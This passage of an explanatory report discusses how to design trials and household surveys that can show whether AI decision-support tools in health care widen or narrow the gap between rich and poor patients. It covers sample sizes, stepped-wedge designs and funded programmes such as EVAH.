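Each group contains only 4,500 patients, half the total, so the variance of its estimated effect (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) is twice that of the overall estimate. The variance of the difference between the two groups' effects is the sum of their variances, or four times that of the overall effect. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of patients, the trial needs four times as many patients, or 36,000, to detect a difference between the groups as large as the overall effect.

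With only 9,000 patients, the chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in the tool's effect between the two groups is about 29%. The chance reaches 80% only if the difference is two points. At a failure rate of 2%, a difference that large would require the tool to prevent every failure in one group and none in the other.

| What the trial should detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| An overall effect of 1 point | 9,000 |
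| A 1-point difference in effect between the poorer and richer halves | 36,000 |
| A 1-point difference between the poorest fifth and everyone else | 56,250 |
| A 1-point difference between the poorest and richest fifths | 90,000 |
| A half-point difference between the poorer and richer halves | 144,000 |

These figures assume that outcomes are equally variable in every group. The comparison between the poorest and richest fifths uses only 36,000 of the 90,000 patients. Researchers could therefore save a lot of money by recruiting 18,000 people from each of those fifths and no one from the other three.

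Most trials are much smaller than this. The app trials that Abdelmalak and colleagues reviewed had a median of 85 participants, and randomised trials of AI in heart care had a median of 455 patients, according to *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*. When such a trial reports no significant difference between rich and poor patients, it is usually too small to show whether one exists.

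Researchers can make the task easier by choosing a more common outcome than treatment failure, such as whether a patient got the right medicine. They also need to record each patient's wealth, which requires extra questions about the household, and to work where both rich and poor people seek care.

### Studies that could measure the gap

Even a huge trial in clinics can miss a growing gap, because it leaves out people who don't go to a clinic. Suppose that 80% of the richest fifth and 30% of the poorest fifth go to a clinic when they fall ill, and the rest get no treatment. Suppose also that decision support raises the share of clinic patients who get the right treatment from 50% to 60%, for rich and poor alike. Among everyone who falls ill, that share then rises from 40% to 48% in the richest fifth and from 15% to 18% in the poorest, so the gap grows from 25 to 30 percentage points.

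| Share who get the right treatment | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic patients, without the tool | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Clinic patients, with the tool | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| All sick people, without the tool | 15% | 40% | 25 points |
| All sick people, with the tool | 18% | 48% | 30 points |

The clinic trial would correctly show that the tool works equally well for rich and poor patients. But the absolute gap in the population grows by 5 points, because a larger share of rich people attend the clinic.

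Researchers could use a household survey to measure how treatment changes among richer and poorer households after an AI tool is introduced. Before the tool arrives, interviewers visit a random sample of homes and ask who has been ill, whether they sought care and what treatment they got. They also record possessions and housing materials, which researchers can use to rank households by wealth. Interviewers later repeat the survey so that researchers can compare the results for each group.

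The survey also needs a comparison group. A ministry that can't supply every district at once can draw lots to decide the order in which districts get the tool. Researchers can then compare districts that have it with those still waiting, and no district has to go without permanently. Comparing them on the same date keeps a nationwide change, such as a drug shortage, from being mistaken for an effect of the tool. Only two of the 31 trials in the heart-care review used this design, called a stepped-wedge trial.

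Interviewing 20,000 people across 40 districts is more informative than interviewing 20,000 across ten, because neighbours share the same clinics and roads. If some districts are much poorer than others, the ministry can hold separate draws for poor and rich districts so that some of each start at every stage.

Researchers should publish the outcome for each wealth quintile, with and without the AI tool, so that readers can calculate the absolute and relative gaps. The quintiles should be national, because the poorest fifth of patients at a private clinic in Nairobi may be better off than most Kenyans.

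Researchers can't stage the introduction of a chatbot that anyone can already download, but they could offer free data and a short lesson to people in randomly chosen villages, then compare the health of everyone in those villages with that of people elsewhere. This would measure the effect of encouraging people to use the chatbot. The result would be hard to interpret if few people took up the offer.

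### Trials with funding

The largest programme likely to produce such evidence is Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH). The Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome launched it on 20 February 2026 with $60 million over three years, according to Citizen Digital's *APHRC joins Ksh.7.7B global initiative to strengthen AI in health across Africa* (2026). It covers sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, runs it with the African Population and Health Research Center in Nairobi.

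J-PAL's *Request for Proposals* (2026) invited evaluations of AI decision support for community and primary care workers. Teams could apply for up to $1 million to study how a tool works in practice over 3 to 12 months, or up to $3 million to measure its impact over 12 to 24 months. The outcomes include diagnosis, referral, consultation time, costs and patients' health, and the funders wanted access and outcomes analysed by gender, age and geography. They excluded tools that patients use themselves, so this round won't show whether health chatbots help rich people more than poor people.

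J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health Initiative Application Guidelines* ask applicants whether their study design can reveal different effects by characteristics such as gender, income and location. Applicants have up to 200 words to answer this and to explain who might benefit most and how typical their clinics are, compared with up to 1,000 words for the evaluation design. Teams proposing a randomised trial must also justify their sample size for every impact they plan to measure. If the funders apply that rule to comparisons between groups, they will identify trials that are too small for their planned equity analysis.

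Combining four trials with 9,000 patients each could provide the 36,000 needed in the earlier example, provided they tested similar tools and measured wealth and outcomes in the same way. The funders would have to agree on those measures before the trials began. J-PAL requires the teams it funds to let others synthesise their findings.

Applications closed on 1 April 2026. J-PAL expected to send the first notifications in June, after which the funders would make further checks. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative* page names no funded study, so the trials, their outcomes and their end dates are not yet public. A two-year study that began in January 2027 would end around the start of 2029.

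Global Health EDCTP3, an EU-backed funder of health research in Africa, is also investing more than €10 million in five tuberculosis research projects, including work on AI-powered X-ray analysis (*From AI-powered X-ray analysis to rapid blood tests*, 2026). The Ugandan trial described earlier compares X-ray screening beside a health facility with screening elsewhere in the community, and uses the number of people who start treatment as an outcome. It could also show which approach narrows the gap if the researchers report that number by patients' wealth and distance from the facility.

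Governments may have to make major decisions before any of these results arrive. Horizon 1000, for example, is meant to reach all its clinics by 2028. If Rwanda randomly chose which clinics joined after the first test sites, and surveyed the households around them beforehand, the expansion could serve as a trial of whether AI narrows the gap.
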